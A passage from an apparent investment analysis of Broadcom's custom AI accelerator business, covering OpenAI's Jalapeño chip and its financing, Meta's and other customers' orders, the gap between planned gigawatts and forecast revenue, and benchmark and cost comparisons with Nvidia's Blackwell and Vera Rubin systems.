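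The 10 gigawatts were therefore closer to a target than an order. Part of the total was firmer by June 2026, when Tan told analysts that Broadcom had "a contractual commitment to deploy 1.3 GW in 2027". He didn't say what OpenAI would owe if it took fewer chips or took them late. In September he called the 1.3 gigawatts a "planned deployment", which may only be a looser description of the same contract.

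If the total stays at 10 gigawatts, less than 3.7 gigawatts will remain for 2029, and anything OpenAI installs in late 2026 will reduce that further. Deployment would then peak in 2028 and fall by at least a quarter the next year. By the end of 2027, more than 40 percent of the time allowed will have passed, but OpenAI will have deployed only a little over 13 percent of the capacity.

### Jalapeño and the chips after it

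OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño on June 24 and planned a first deployment by the end of the year (OpenAI, 2026). Engineering samples were already running models in the lab. Earlier in June, Tan said that Broadcom had delivered silicon to OpenAI and expected production in late 2026, so Broadcom probably shipped few Jalapeño chips in the quarter to August 2. In September, Tan spoke of "production shipments" for Google's v8i and Meta's next accelerator, but said only that Broadcom had "shipped" Jalapeño and would continue to do so.

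Broadcom's role is narrower than the 2025 announcement suggested. Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, is contributing its expertise in boards, racks and complete systems. Broadcom may therefore get less revenue from OpenAI's planned capacity than it would if it supplied whole racks.

OpenAI says Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of design work to the middle of 2024, about two years before the first shipments. The two-year figure is the better guide to when later chips might arrive, because after tape-out the factory must still produce samples, and engineers must test them and sometimes correct the design, before a chip is ready for a data center.

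In September Tan said that Jalapeño's successor was "approaching tape-out" and that a third generation was in development. SiliconANGLE reported that the third chip was still at the concept stage. If the second chip reaches tape-out around the end of 2026 and needs about a year to reach volume production, it will be ready just in time for 2028. A serious fault in the first samples could delay volume production by several months.

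Tan did not say how the 5 gigawatts are split between the two chips. If the successor were late, OpenAI could install more Jalapeño chips instead, provided Broadcom had arranged to make them. But Jalapeño will be about two years old by then, and OpenAI might prefer to spend the money on newer GPUs.

### Microsoft's part in the first phase

Before the June launch, a report by The Information raised doubts about whether OpenAI could pay for even the first chips. The first phase would cost about $18 billion, and Broadcom would finance production only if Microsoft committed to buying about 40 percent of the chips, according to The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent*. Microsoft would put those chips in its own data centers and rent them to OpenAI, but it could refuse, which would change the financing terms, according to Newsquawk's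 *OpenAI’s AI chip deal with Broadcom (AVGO) hits USD 18bln financing snag*. Sachin Katti, a manager at OpenAI, called the dependence on Microsoft "financially unattractive" in an internal message.

If the report is right, Broadcom doubted OpenAI's credit enough to want a stronger company to buy part of the first batch. Microsoft had a reason to help, since it held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the reorganization they agreed on in October 2025. At the launch, Tan named Microsoft as one of the partners whose data centers would use the chip, but he did not mention a purchase. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* still described the 40 percent as a reported Broadcom demand.

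By October Broadcom was arranging more than $50 billion of financing for OpenAI's chips, and Apollo and Blackstone were in talks to lend part of it, according to Yicai's *博通计划为OpenAI定制芯片项目融资逾500亿美元* (2026). At $35 billion a gigawatt, the figure for Anthropic's first gigawatt, $50 billion would cover about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly what OpenAI plans to deploy in 2027. The program was therefore still going ahead at full size, but some of the money was not yet in place three months before 2027 began.

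Producing the chips for OpenAI's full 10 gigawatts could cost up to $180 billion, according to The Information, or $18 billion a gigawatt. Mizuho's estimate for Anthropic implies $12 billion a gigawatt. At those rates, 1.3 gigawatts would bring Broadcom roughly $16 billion to $23 billion, or 14 to 20 percent of its forecast AI revenue for fiscal 2027, if all the chips ship before that fiscal year ends in October.

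### Whether OpenAI can pay

OpenAI's revenue growth has reportedly stalled since Tan gave his forecast. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's internal expectations. Annualized revenue projects a short period's sales over a full year, but OpenAI declined to say how it calculates the figure.

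The slowdown was abrupt, since revenue had grown 50 percent between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). That article relies on the same anonymously sourced *Wall Street Journal* report, so the two articles are not independent evidence. Both link the slowdown to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. Two flat months after such a strong quarter may be only a pause, and a better model could end it. OpenAI told Forlini that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising revenue was "scaling rapidly".

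OpenAI's losses are a larger problem than two months without growth. Landymore put OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion. Annualized revenue of $50 billion is about $12.5 billion a quarter, so OpenAI was spending more than two dollars for every dollar it took in. Anthropic nearly broke even on its operations in the quarter to September.

OpenAI still has enough money for its 2027 commitment. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, and The Information reported that it expects to use $45 billion in cash in 2026. At that rate, the money would last almost three years.

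Anthropic probably pays about $7 billion a year for each gigawatt of chips it leases. On similar terms, OpenAI would pay about $9 billion a year for 1.3 gigawatts. If it added 5 gigawatts in 2028, the annual cost would rise to about $45 billion, or 90 percent of its current revenue, before it paid for power, staff or any other supplier's chips.

OpenAI can therefore afford the 2028 plan only if its revenue grows several times over or investors keep covering its losses. Tan's case for the plan assumes rapid growth. He thinks each gigawatt could bring in $30 billion a year, so 6.3 gigawatts would bring in $189 billion, nearly four times OpenAI's current revenue. At the third quarter's growth rate, OpenAI would pass $189 billion within a year.

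Investors have become more hesitant. Forlini cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target valuation and the amount it sought. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, and because of the long lead times, it would need to place many of its 2028 orders that year. A successful listing could pay for those orders, as Anthropic's listing helped pay for its orders, but a delayed or disappointing one would force OpenAI to choose among its suppliers. In September, Tan said that Anthropic's credit would change with its listing but that he had "less clarity" about OpenAI.

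### OpenAI's other chip suppliers

In October 2025 OpenAI also agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of chips from AMD, and Nvidia planned to supply systems for at least 10 gigawatts and invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, according to Tech Digest. Together with Broadcom's 10 gigawatts, that made at least 26 gigawatts. OpenAI can hardly pay for all of these multiyear plans without far more revenue than it has now.

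If OpenAI has to cut back, it has reasons both to keep Jalapeño and to drop it. If running models on Jalapeño costs half as much as on a GPU, as Tan claims, it should be the last program OpenAI cuts. OpenAI has also paid for the design and could not recover that money by canceling. On the other hand, Jalapeño handles only inference, and OpenAI needs less inference capacity when customers use its products less than it expected. The AMD agreement also gives OpenAI an option to buy AMD shares, according to Reuters, whereas buying from Broadcom earns it no stock.

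Neither Forlini nor Landymore reports any cut to OpenAI's plans for Jalapeño. The 1.3 gigawatts for 2027 look reasonably safe, because OpenAI has the cash and Broadcom has a contract. The 5 gigawatts for 2028 look less likely now than they did in September, when OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly.

### Meta's 3 gigawatts

Meta has ordered 1 of the 3 gigawatts that Tan expects it to deploy. In June he said that Broadcom expected to deploy the 3 gigawatts by the end of 2028 under a partnership with Meta, announced in April, that covers several generations of MTIA. Broadcom had received an order for the first gigawatt, which included networking as well as accelerators, and would start delivering it in the second half of 2027. In September Tan repeated the 3-gigawatt figure, this time as "line of sight", and said that Broadcom would deliver three MTIA generations by the end of 2027.

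The order will probably add little to fiscal 2027. If Tan meant the calendar year, only the first four months of deliveries, July to October, fall before Broadcom's fiscal year ends. Most of the first gigawatt, and nearly all of the other two, would count toward fiscal 2028 or later.

Broadcom also expected production shipments of an MTIA accelerator in the quarter that ended November 1, 2026, well before deliveries on the one-gigawatt order begin. Those chips must belong to a separate order, and Tan did not give its size.

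Meta is a safer customer than OpenAI, even though it has ordered less. It can pay for its chips without outside financing, and it needs them partly for a business it already has. Tan said the accelerator due in the November quarter was for inference and for recommendation, which is choosing the posts, videos and ads each user sees. That demand doesn't depend on people paying for a chatbot. Meta could still decide to buy more GPUs instead, and with three generations of MTIA in less than two years, it has several chances to reconsider before it orders the remaining 2 gigawatts.

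### The two unnamed customers

Broadcom's other two XPU customers had placed purchase orders worth $6 billion by June. Tan expected shipments to them to begin in late 2026 and speed up in 2027. He did not mention these orders when listing the shipments planned for the November quarter, so Broadcom will probably deliver most of the $6 billion in fiscal 2027 or later. If Broadcom delivered the full amount in fiscal 2027, it would make up about 5 percent of the $115 billion forecast.

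In September Tan described the plans of the four named customers but gave no update on the other two. He told Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein that four of the six were "simply going to be huge", which implies that he expects much less from the remaining two. Their orders are still useful evidence because they are in dollars, so we can use them without assuming a figure for revenue per gigawatt. But outsiders do not know who the two customers are, so they cannot check whether the buyers have the buildings, power and money to take the chips on time.

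The following amounts for the customers other than Google and Anthropic come from Tan's statements in June and September. The 2029 figure is what would remain of OpenAI's 10 gigawatts.

| Customer | Ordered or under contract | Expected beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 | More than 5 gigawatts in 2028; less than 3.7 gigawatts in 2029 |
| Meta | 1 gigawatt, with deliveries starting in the second half of 2027 | 2 more gigawatts by the end of 2028 |
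| Two unnamed customers | $6 billion of purchase orders | Faster shipments in 2027, with no amount given |

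## Converting gigawatts into revenue

Customers plan to add about 30 gigawatts in 2027 and 2028, and Broadcom forecasts $345 billion of AI revenue for those two fiscal years, or about $11.5 billion per gigawatt. But Tan said on the September call that Broadcom's sales per gigawatt were $20 billion to $30 billion. Either Broadcom's sales per gigawatt are much lower than Tan said, or it expects to supply far fewer than 30 gigawatts in that time.

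### Stacy Rasgon's sum and Tan's two answers

According to StatementDog, Bernstein analyst Rasgon added up the plans Tan had just described and counted roughly 10 gigawatts for 2027, including about 6 for Anthropic and OpenAI, and roughly 20 for 2028, including about 15 for the same two companies. Dividing the revenue forecasts by those totals gave $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. Rasgon asked whether that was the right level, since a competitor had suggested about $40 billion, and whether it would rise as the chips improved.

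Tan gave the total for 2027 himself in June, when he told Rasgon that Broadcom was "planning to ship 10 GW in 2027", with more of it in the second half, according to MarketBeat. He has not published a gigawatt figure for Google, so outsiders can't divide the remaining 4 gigawatts or so among the other four customers. In September he also accepted the two-year total, saying that the six customers' demand would be 30 gigawatts if the sites and chips were in place.

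On price, Tan treated Rasgon's low figure as good news. He said an XPU costs less than half as much as a GPU and told Rasgon, "you made my point exactly." Later, Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho asked how dollars per gigawatt would change with future generations of XPU. Tan replied that the value of Broadcom's products in each gigawatt was between $20 billion and $30 billion and would stay in that range. He did not explain how this fitted with Rasgon's figure.

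| | Customers' plans | Forecast AI revenue | Revenue per gigawatt if all the plans go ahead | Capacity the revenue would buy at $20–30 billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | About 10 gigawatts | $115 billion | $11.5 billion | 3.8–5.8 gigawatts |
| 2028 | About 20 gigawatts | $230 billion | $11.5 billion | 7.7–11.5 gigawatts |
| Both years | About 30 gigawatts | $345 billion | $11.5 billion | 11.5–17 gigawatts |

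At Tan's price, 30 gigawatts would bring in $600 billion to $900 billion. Anthropic's 5 gigawatts for 2027 would be worth at least $100 billion. That would leave at most $15 billion of the $115 billion forecast for Google, OpenAI, Meta, the two unnamed customers and Broadcom's networking chip sales to other companies. Google alone is supposed to buy tens of billions of dollars of TPUs a year, so the plans, the price and the forecast can't all be right for the same twelve months.

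The true gap is probably a little larger, because the AI revenue forecast includes switches and optical parts for GPU data centers, while the 30 gigawatts do not include those sites. If a tenth of AI revenue came from those sites, Broadcom would earn only about $10.4 billion from each gigawatt of XPUs.

### Plans that Broadcom does not expect to be met on time

Tan explained that Broadcom based its forecast on what it expects to ship rather than on the gigawatts customers want. To allow for unfinished sites, he said, Broadcom had "conservatively" judged that "somewhat less" than 30 gigawatts would go into production over the two fiscal years.

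This must be part of the answer, but "somewhat less" understates the gap. If the true figure were 25 gigawatts, $345 billion would still be only $13.8 billion per gigawatt. Broadcom would have to assume that 13 of the 30 gigawatts arrive after October 2028 or never to reach even the bottom of Tan's range, and more than 18 to reach the top.

Tan's June statement makes the explanation harder to accept. Late buildings could explain why customers install fewer than 10 gigawatts in 2027, but Tan said Broadcom planned to *ship* 10 gigawatts that year, and on the same call he forecast revenue only "in excess of $100 billion". Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen pointed out that Tan had earlier spoken of $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, which for 10 gigawatts "implies a much larger number than $100 billion". Tan replied that content per gigawatt would rise, which would widen the gap.

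Broadcom's purchase commitments fit its $115 billion forecast better than they fit sales of 10 gigawatts at Tan's price of $20 billion per gigawatt. Its commitments for fiscal 2027 stood at $55.2 billion in May. At the August gross margin, that year's chips would cost about $44 billion to make if the forecast is right, but about $72 billion if Broadcom sold 10 gigawatts at Tan's price. This suggests that the forecast isn't a heavily discounted version of a $200 billion plan, though Broadcom may have added to its commitments since May. The comparison can't show whether Broadcom is planning for fewer gigawatts or for less revenue from each.

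StatementDog's transcript contains several misheard words, so the wording of Tan's answer needs checking. For example, it has Tan comparing Jalapeño with "very robust GPUs", where Millward has "Vera Rubin GPUs", the name of an Nvidia product. The "won't" in Tan's sentence about shipping $350 billion should also be "will", because otherwise his next remark, that this did not require all 30 gigawatts to be deployed in the period, makes no sense. The $20 billion to $30 billion range is unlikely to be misheard, since Tan gave it twice in the same answer.

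### Fiscal years and early shipments

Tan also reminded Rasgon that the forecasts were for fiscal years, which end about two months before calendar years. If the customers' plans are for calendar years, the comparison leaves out the last two months of 2028, when shipments should be at their highest, and includes the last two months of 2026, when they should be much lower.

Switching from fiscal to calendar years has a modest effect. If AI revenue grows by about 12 percent a quarter in fiscal 2027 and 23 percent a quarter from fiscal 2028 onward, the switch removes about $16 billion from the total and adds about $62 billion. The new total is $391 billion, or $13 billion for each of the 30 planned gigawatts. At Tan's price, it would pay for 13 to 20 gigawatts, at least 10 short of the plan.

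Shipping chips before a site is ready has the opposite effect. If every chip goes into service two months after Broadcom ships it, shipments from November 2026 to October 2028 supply the sites that open in calendar 2027 and 2028, and no calendar adjustment is needed. If the delay is six months, the same shipments supply sites that open between about May 2027 and April 2029. Customers plan to add more capacity each year, so that later period should include more than 30 gigawatts, and Broadcom would earn less than $11.5 billion per gigawatt.

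The planned deployment dates are loose. In June, Tan described an agreement with Anthropic for 5 gigawatts of next-generation capacity "beginning in 2027", so some of it could arrive in 2028. In September, he expected Anthropic to deploy 5 gigawatts of TPU v8i "in 2027". Moving some of that capacity into 2028 would narrow the gap for 2027 but widen it for 2028, since Tan presents Anthropic's 10 gigawatts for 2028 as an addition. The gap for the two years together would narrow only if some capacity slipped past the end of fiscal 2028.

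### Google and its other suppliers

Some of the 30 gigawatts of capacity might use chips that Broadcom doesn't sell. Google is buying TPU v8t chips from MediaTek, and Tan said in June that he expected "some diversity of sources" there. If Google's part includes MediaTek's chips, Broadcom may earn only networking revenue from the capacity that uses them.

This can't close the gap either, because most of the planned capacity is for other companies. Anthropic and OpenAI together account for at least 21.3 of the 30 gigawatts. At $20 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would bring in $426 billion, $81 billion more than Broadcom forecasts from all its AI customers.

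Google might also collect some of the money that Anthropic spends on TPUs, which could explain why Anthropic spends more per gigawatt than Broadcom earns. It doesn't explain Tan's range, because he described that as "our content," which should exclude anything Google keeps. If Google pays for the chips, Broadcom still makes the sale but bills Google instead of Anthropic.

Google's purchases offer a rough check on the price per gigawatt. Morgan Stanley's estimate of Google's share implies that Google would account for less than $46 billion of the $115 billion forecast. If Google takes 3 of the roughly 4 gigawatts that are not for Anthropic or OpenAI in 2027, they would be worth about $35 billion at Rasgon's figure and $60 billion to $90 billion at Tan's. Rasgon's figure fits much better, although the 3 gigawatts are only an assumption and MediaTek could supply some of them.

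### Chips or whole racks

Broadcom would get far more revenue per gigawatt by selling complete racks, because the price would include processors, memory, power equipment and other parts that it buys from suppliers. Tan's range and the forecast could both be roughly right if the range is the value of complete systems and the forecast assumes mostly chips.

Anthropic's earlier orders partly support this idea. The company ordered $21 billion of Ironwood systems in 2025 and is deploying about 1 gigawatt of Ironwood in 2026. If those orders are for that gigawatt, Broadcom is earning about $21 billion on it, just inside Tan's range. Mizuho's estimate for 2027 works out to only about $12 billion per gigawatt. A switch from systems to chips between the two years would explain much of the drop.

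Management's statements about racks conflict, so gross margin is better evidence. The chip revenue that Broadcom added between the May and August quarters had a gross margin of roughly 60 percent, which would be surprisingly high if much of it had come from reselling other companies' parts. Broadcom was shipping Ironwood to Anthropic in high volume at the time, so the margin also casts doubt on whether the $21 billion was for complete racks.

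A difference between chips and racks is still the most likely reason for a gap this large, because it is the only one of these explanations that could double the revenue per gigawatt without a third or more of the planned capacity arriving late. Some delay probably contributes too. The safer figure for converting a customer's plan into forecast revenue is $11 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt, because it follows from management's own totals. Multiplying the announced gigawatts by $20 billion or more would include revenue that Broadcom has not forecast.

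If Tan's higher range is correct for the chips alone, Broadcom could reach $345 billion even if customers completed little more than half of their plans. This reading is the most favorable for investors, but it also conflicts most with Tan's description of the shortfall as slight.

### Why better chips may not bring in more per gigawatt

Each generation of XPU costs more than the last, so it seems natural that Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt should rise. Tan's reason for expecting it to stay level is that each chip also draws more power, so that fewer of them fit within a gigawatt. Revenue per gigawatt depends on the price of a chip relative to the power it uses:

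Revenue per gigawatt = (price per accelerator ÷ watts per accelerator) × 1 billion

If Broadcom receives $40,000, including networking, for each accelerator in the earlier two-kilowatt example, it receives $20 billion for the 500,000 accelerators that a gigawatt can power. If the next generation draws four kilowatts and sells for $80,000, a gigawatt powers 250,000 accelerators and Broadcom still receives $20 billion. At $100,000 each, it would receive $25 billion, and at $60,000, $15 billion. Revenue per gigawatt stays level only if price and power rise in the same proportion, which isn't guaranteed.

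Tan has given different answers about this. In June he told Ben Reitzes of the research firm Melius that dollars per gigawatt were "relatively stable", for the same reason he gave in September. Later on the same call he told Buchalter that Broadcom's content per gigawatt "will increase" from one generation to the next, because future XPUs will contain more memory, several pieces of silicon and even general-purpose processor cores. Adding those parts raises a chip's price by more than its power use if they replace something the customer used to buy elsewhere. For example, a processor core inside the XPU brings Broadcom money that might have gone to the maker of a separate processor, while the whole system's power use may hardly change.

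The forecast fits the first answer better, because planned capacity and forecast revenue both double between 2027 and 2028, leaving revenue per gigawatt unchanged. If content per gigawatt were rising, 20 gigawatts in 2028 should bring in more than twice as much as 10 gigawatts in 2027, unless Broadcom expects a larger share of the 2028 plans to be late. Growth in Broadcom's AI revenue therefore depends almost entirely on customers adding gigawatts, with little coming from the higher prices of new chips.

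### The comparison with Nvidia

The competitor to which Rasgon attributed $40 billion per gigawatt is almost certainly Nvidia. StatementDog's transcript puts the number in square brackets, as it does other words that the transcriber seems to have been unsure of. Broadcom's $11.5 billion is 29 percent of that figure, and Tan's range of $20 billion to $30 billion is 50 to 75 percent. Tan's claim that XPUs cost less than half as much as GPUs is therefore consistent with the $11.5 billion that Rasgon calculated, but not with the range that Tan gave Rakesh minutes later.

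The comparison is also uneven because Nvidia sells processors, switches and software along with its GPUs, and ships much of its equipment as complete racks. A customer that buys only chips from Broadcom must pay someone else for the boards, cabinets and remaining processors, as OpenAI does with Celestica. Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt may be lower because it supplies less of the system, and the customer's total bill could be much closer to that for an Nvidia system. The $35 billion that lenders provided for Anthropic's first gigawatt suggests this, although that sum may cover more than equipment.

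Chips are only part of the cost of a data center. Reitzes recalled in June that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had put the total at more than $50 billion per gigawatt, rising toward $100 billion by the end of the decade, with computing equipment responsible for much of the increase. This is an analyst's recollection of a remark by a company that sells such equipment, so it gives only a sense of scale. Halving a $40 billion chip bill would save $20 billion, which is a large saving but only 20 to 40 percent of a total in that range.

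Which chip is cheaper to use depends on how much work it does per gigawatt as well as its price per gigawatt. A gigawatt of XPUs that costs half as much as a gigawatt of GPUs saves the customer nothing if it produces half as many answers. For Tan's claim to hold, the XPUs must do at least comparable work with the same power, and only measurements of the chips running real models can establish that.

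## What specifications and tests show about custom chips and Nvidia's GPUs

In September Tan made four claims about how Broadcom's chips compare with Nvidia's:

- Google's TPU v8i is comparable to Nvidia's Vera Rubin, or better.
- OpenAI's Jalapeño beats Nvidia's Grace Blackwell Ultra on performance per watt, latency and throughput.
- Jalapeño is comparable to Vera Rubin on OpenAI's own workloads.
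- An XPU costs half as much as a GPU, or less.

OpenAI has published measurements for the comparison with Grace Blackwell Ultra. Much less evidence supports Tan's two comparisons with Vera Rubin, and whether XPUs cost half as much depends on which cost he means.

Nvidia's GB300 (Grace Blackwell Ultra) and slightly older GB200 systems combine Blackwell GPUs with the company's own general-purpose processors, usually with 72 GPUs to a rack. The next generation, Vera Rubin, was just starting to reach customers in August 2026.

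### Jalapeño and Grace Blackwell

*Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports OpenAI's measurements from running three public models on InferenceX, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis that covers the whole process of answering a request. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) and an answer of about 1,000. OpenAI compared the chips without speculative decoding, a common shortcut in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once.

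In each pair below, Jalapeño's figure comes first.

| Model and Nvidia system | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt | Time to complete a request | Shortest time between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, GB200 | 85,448 and 44,960 | 1.03 and 1.80 seconds | 0.69 and 1.87 milliseconds |
| DeepSeek R1, GB300 | 19,641 and 11,781 | 1.65 and 5.99 seconds | 1.43 and 5.90 milliseconds |
| Kimi K2.5, GB300 | 18,195 and 11,862 | 1.56 and 5.31 seconds | 1.44 and 5.48 milliseconds |

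Jalapeño led on all of these measures, but no customer would get the best throughput and the best speed at the same time, because throughput is highest when a chip handles many users' requests in one large batch and responses are fastest when it handles very few. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño was ahead across the whole range it tested.

Tan's claim about throughput is true per watt but not per chip. OpenAI divided each chip's output by its rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 watts for the GB300. Multiplying the results by rated power shows that one GB300 processed 20 percent more tokens per second than one Jalapeño on DeepSeek R1, and 30 percent more on Kimi K2.5. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* put the GB300's lead at 20 to 25 percent.

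Rated chip power also excludes the power used by the rest of the system. According to Shan and colleagues, 128 Jalapeño chips and their processors fill two racks and draw about 160 kilowatts, roughly as much as one GB300 rack. If the two systems draw the same power, Jalapeño's advantage at peak throughput shrinks from 1.7 times to about 1.5 on DeepSeek R1, and from 1.5 to about 1.4 on Kimi K2.5.

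OpenAI's most dramatic figure is much less useful. At the fastest speed a GB300 could reach on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño produced about 104 times as much output per kilowatt. But the GB300 was serving almost no users at that speed, and a data center operator would not run it that way.

These numbers come from OpenAI. Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis watched the benchmark run in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that the models scored as well on a math test as they do on Nvidia's chips, but they did not run the full set of tests. They also had not seen results for long conversations in which an AI agent uses tools, which put more strain on memory and software than a single question and answer. OpenAI tested the first version of the silicon, and a revised version already in production should do about 25 percent more work per watt. Jalapeño beat Blackwell per watt in almost every scenario, even when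 Shan and colleagues allowed only Nvidia's chips to use speculative decoding.

Tan's claim about Grace Blackwell Ultra is therefore well supported for single questions to public models, if "throughput" means output per watt. It is also his least demanding comparison. Jalapeño uses HBM4, a newer kind of memory than Blackwell has, and Shan and colleagues consider Vera Rubin the right chip to compare it with.

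### Jalapeño and Vera Rubin

Tan attributed his comparison with Vera Rubin to OpenAI's announcement of the previous week, but TNW's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* pointed out that the announcement contains no test against Vera Rubin. OpenAI described Jalapeño's advantage over Blackwell, then wrote that the advantage "widened further" on its own frontier models, without giving figures. Tan may have seen private results, but the public evidence does not cover OpenAI's workloads.

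The closest public comparison uses DeepSeek R1. In July, CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, published the first measurements of a Vera Rubin rack. Shan and colleagues compared these with OpenAI's results for Jalapeño and found that Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt and about the same output per dollar. Only Vera Rubin used speculative decoding, which they estimate cuts the cost of a token to between a third and a fifth of what it would otherwise be. Jalapeño could therefore produce much more output per dollar than Vera Rubin once OpenAI adds it.

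That comparison has weaknesses on both sides. CoreWeave tested an engineering sample, and Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, warned that they had not verified its data. Both chips had early software. Nvidia's has probably improved since July, and most of Jalapeño's output is scheduled for late 2027, when customers will have been using Vera Rubin for more than a year. It is reasonable to call the results so far "comparable", but they come from one aging model and two companies that each benefit from a good result.

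### TPU v8i and Vera Rubin

Vera Rubin's published per-chip specifications are far ahead of v8i's. The v8i figures below come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). The Jalapeño figures and Vera Rubin's arithmetic speed and power come from Shan and colleagues. Vera Rubin's bandwidth comes from *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide by the server maker 2CRSi. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, here on four-bit numbers.

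| | TPU v8i | Jalapeño | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petaflops per chip | 10.1 | 13.4 | 35 |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 8.6 TB/s | 15.4 TB/s | About 22 TB/s |
| Rated power per chip | Not published | 700 W | 1,800–2,300 W |
| Chips in one connected group | Up to 1,152 | 128 in a rack, up to 2,048 | 72 |

In the Vera Rubin column, a GPU's two processor dies count as one chip. 2CRSi lists a higher arithmetic speed, equivalent to 50 petaflops per GPU, but that figure probably includes calculations the chip can skip, so 35 petaflops is the fairer number to compare with Google's.

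Each v8i has the same 288 gigabytes of HBM as a Rubin GPU, but less than a third of the arithmetic speed and about 40 percent of the memory bandwidth, so Tan can't have meant that one v8i matches one Rubin GPU. The larger 8i Max, which Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes as having twice the compute and bandwidth of v8i, would still have less of both than a Rubin GPU.

Tan's claim could still hold for equal amounts of power or money. A Vera Rubin rack draws roughly 190 to 230 kilowatts, or 2.6 to 3.2 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the system. A v8i and its share of the system could draw at most 1.0 to 1.2 kilowatts to match the rack's memory bandwidth per watt, and at most 0.8 to 0.9 kilowatts to match its arithmetic per watt. Google promises that the v8i will deliver up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt, but outsiders can't tell whether it meets either limit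 without a power rating.

Google's chip has a clearer advantage in how many chips can share one fast network. Large mixture-of-experts models constantly send data between chips. More than a thousand chips in a v8i pod can exchange that data over the fast network, while a model spread over more than 72 Rubin GPUs has to use slower links between racks. How much this helps depends on the model, and only a performance test can measure it.

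Outsiders have had little chance to test Google's v8i TPU. In mid-November Google Cloud still listed it as "coming soon" to customers, and SemiAnalysis had not tested it by September. Google has also mostly stayed out of MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies submit results under common rules. According to Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, Google entered its sixth-generation TPU in the inference round published in April 2025, but it entered no TPU in the next round and did not enter Ironwood in the April 2026 round. Nvidia's Vera Rubin has since appeared in MLPerf for the first time, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*.

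This claim has the least evidence of Tan's four, and it matters most to the fiscal 2027 forecast because v8i is the chip he expects Anthropic to install in gigawatt quantities.

### Whether XPUs cost half as much

Ironwood, the chip that Anthropic and Google already use in large numbers, gives some idea of the savings. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) published the first outside tests of it in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*. They ran the open model Qwen3.5 397B on Ironwood and on the B200 and B300 Blackwell GPUs, using eight-bit numbers and no speculative decoding. Then they divided the estimated cost of owning each chip by its output.

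When each user received 100 tokens a second, Ironwood's cost per token was 19 percent below the B200's and 34 percent below the B300's. At 20 tokens a second, where large batches make every chip more efficient, Ironwood's cost was 34 percent below the B200's and 49 percent below the B300's. Only the 49 percent difference comes close to Tan's "half", and at that speed users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token on Ironwood, compared with 2.4 seconds on the B300.

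Ironwood's advantage comes from its lower price, since Nvidia's GPUs produced more per chip over most of the range. The published ratios imply that an outside buyer pays about $1.21 an hour for an Ironwood chip and about $2.26 for a B300, so Tan's claim is roughly right for an hour of one chip's time. Ironwood costs Google itself an estimated $1.03 an hour.

Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs beat Ironwood when they calculate with four-bit numbers, a feature Ironwood lacks that makes the work faster but somewhat less accurate. When GB300 racks processed prompts on one set of GPUs and generated answers on another, they also produced about 30 percent more output per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times, even with Ironwood priced at Google's internal cost. Google has split the work this way in its own data centers for years but had not finished the software for outside customers, so the tests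 may understate what Google gets from its chips.

These results also allow a very rough estimate of v8i's cost. Google promises up to 80 percent more performance per dollar than Ironwood. With the full gain, the same output at 100 tokens a second would cost about 2.2 times as much on a B200 as on v8i. In a July article, Ibarra and colleagues found that GB200 cost about 1.5 times as much as Vera Rubin at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and 3 times as much at 200. So v8i could plausibly match Vera Rubin on cost. But the estimate combines Google's best-case figure with tests of different models and different Nvidia systems, so it can't replace a direct measurement. In their September article, Ibarra and colleagues also expect v8i to be competitive with Vera Rubin, but they have no test results for it.

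### An example of cost per token

A comparison of Jalapeño with a GB300 shows why it matters which cost Tan means. The comparison is for DeepSeek R1 at peak throughput and uses the output that OpenAI measured.

The purchase prices are assumptions. In their July article, Ibarra and colleagues estimated the total cost of owning a GB300 at $2.36 an hour. A price of $84,000, including financing and the GPU's share of the rack, fits that estimate if the chip runs nonstop for five years and each kilowatt costs $0.20 an hour for electricity, cooling and the building. The power figures assume that both systems draw 160 kilowatts, as above. Jalapeño's price isn't public, so the table shows two cases, one at half the GB300's price per chip and one at half its price per gigawatt.

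| | GB300 | Jalapeño, half the price per chip | Jalapeño, half the price per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price (assumed) | $84,000 | $42,000 | $24,000 |
| Purchase price per hour | $1.92 | $0.96 | $0.55 |
| Power, with share of the system | 2.2 kW | 1.25 kW | 1.25 kW |
| Power and building per hour (assumed) | $0.44 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
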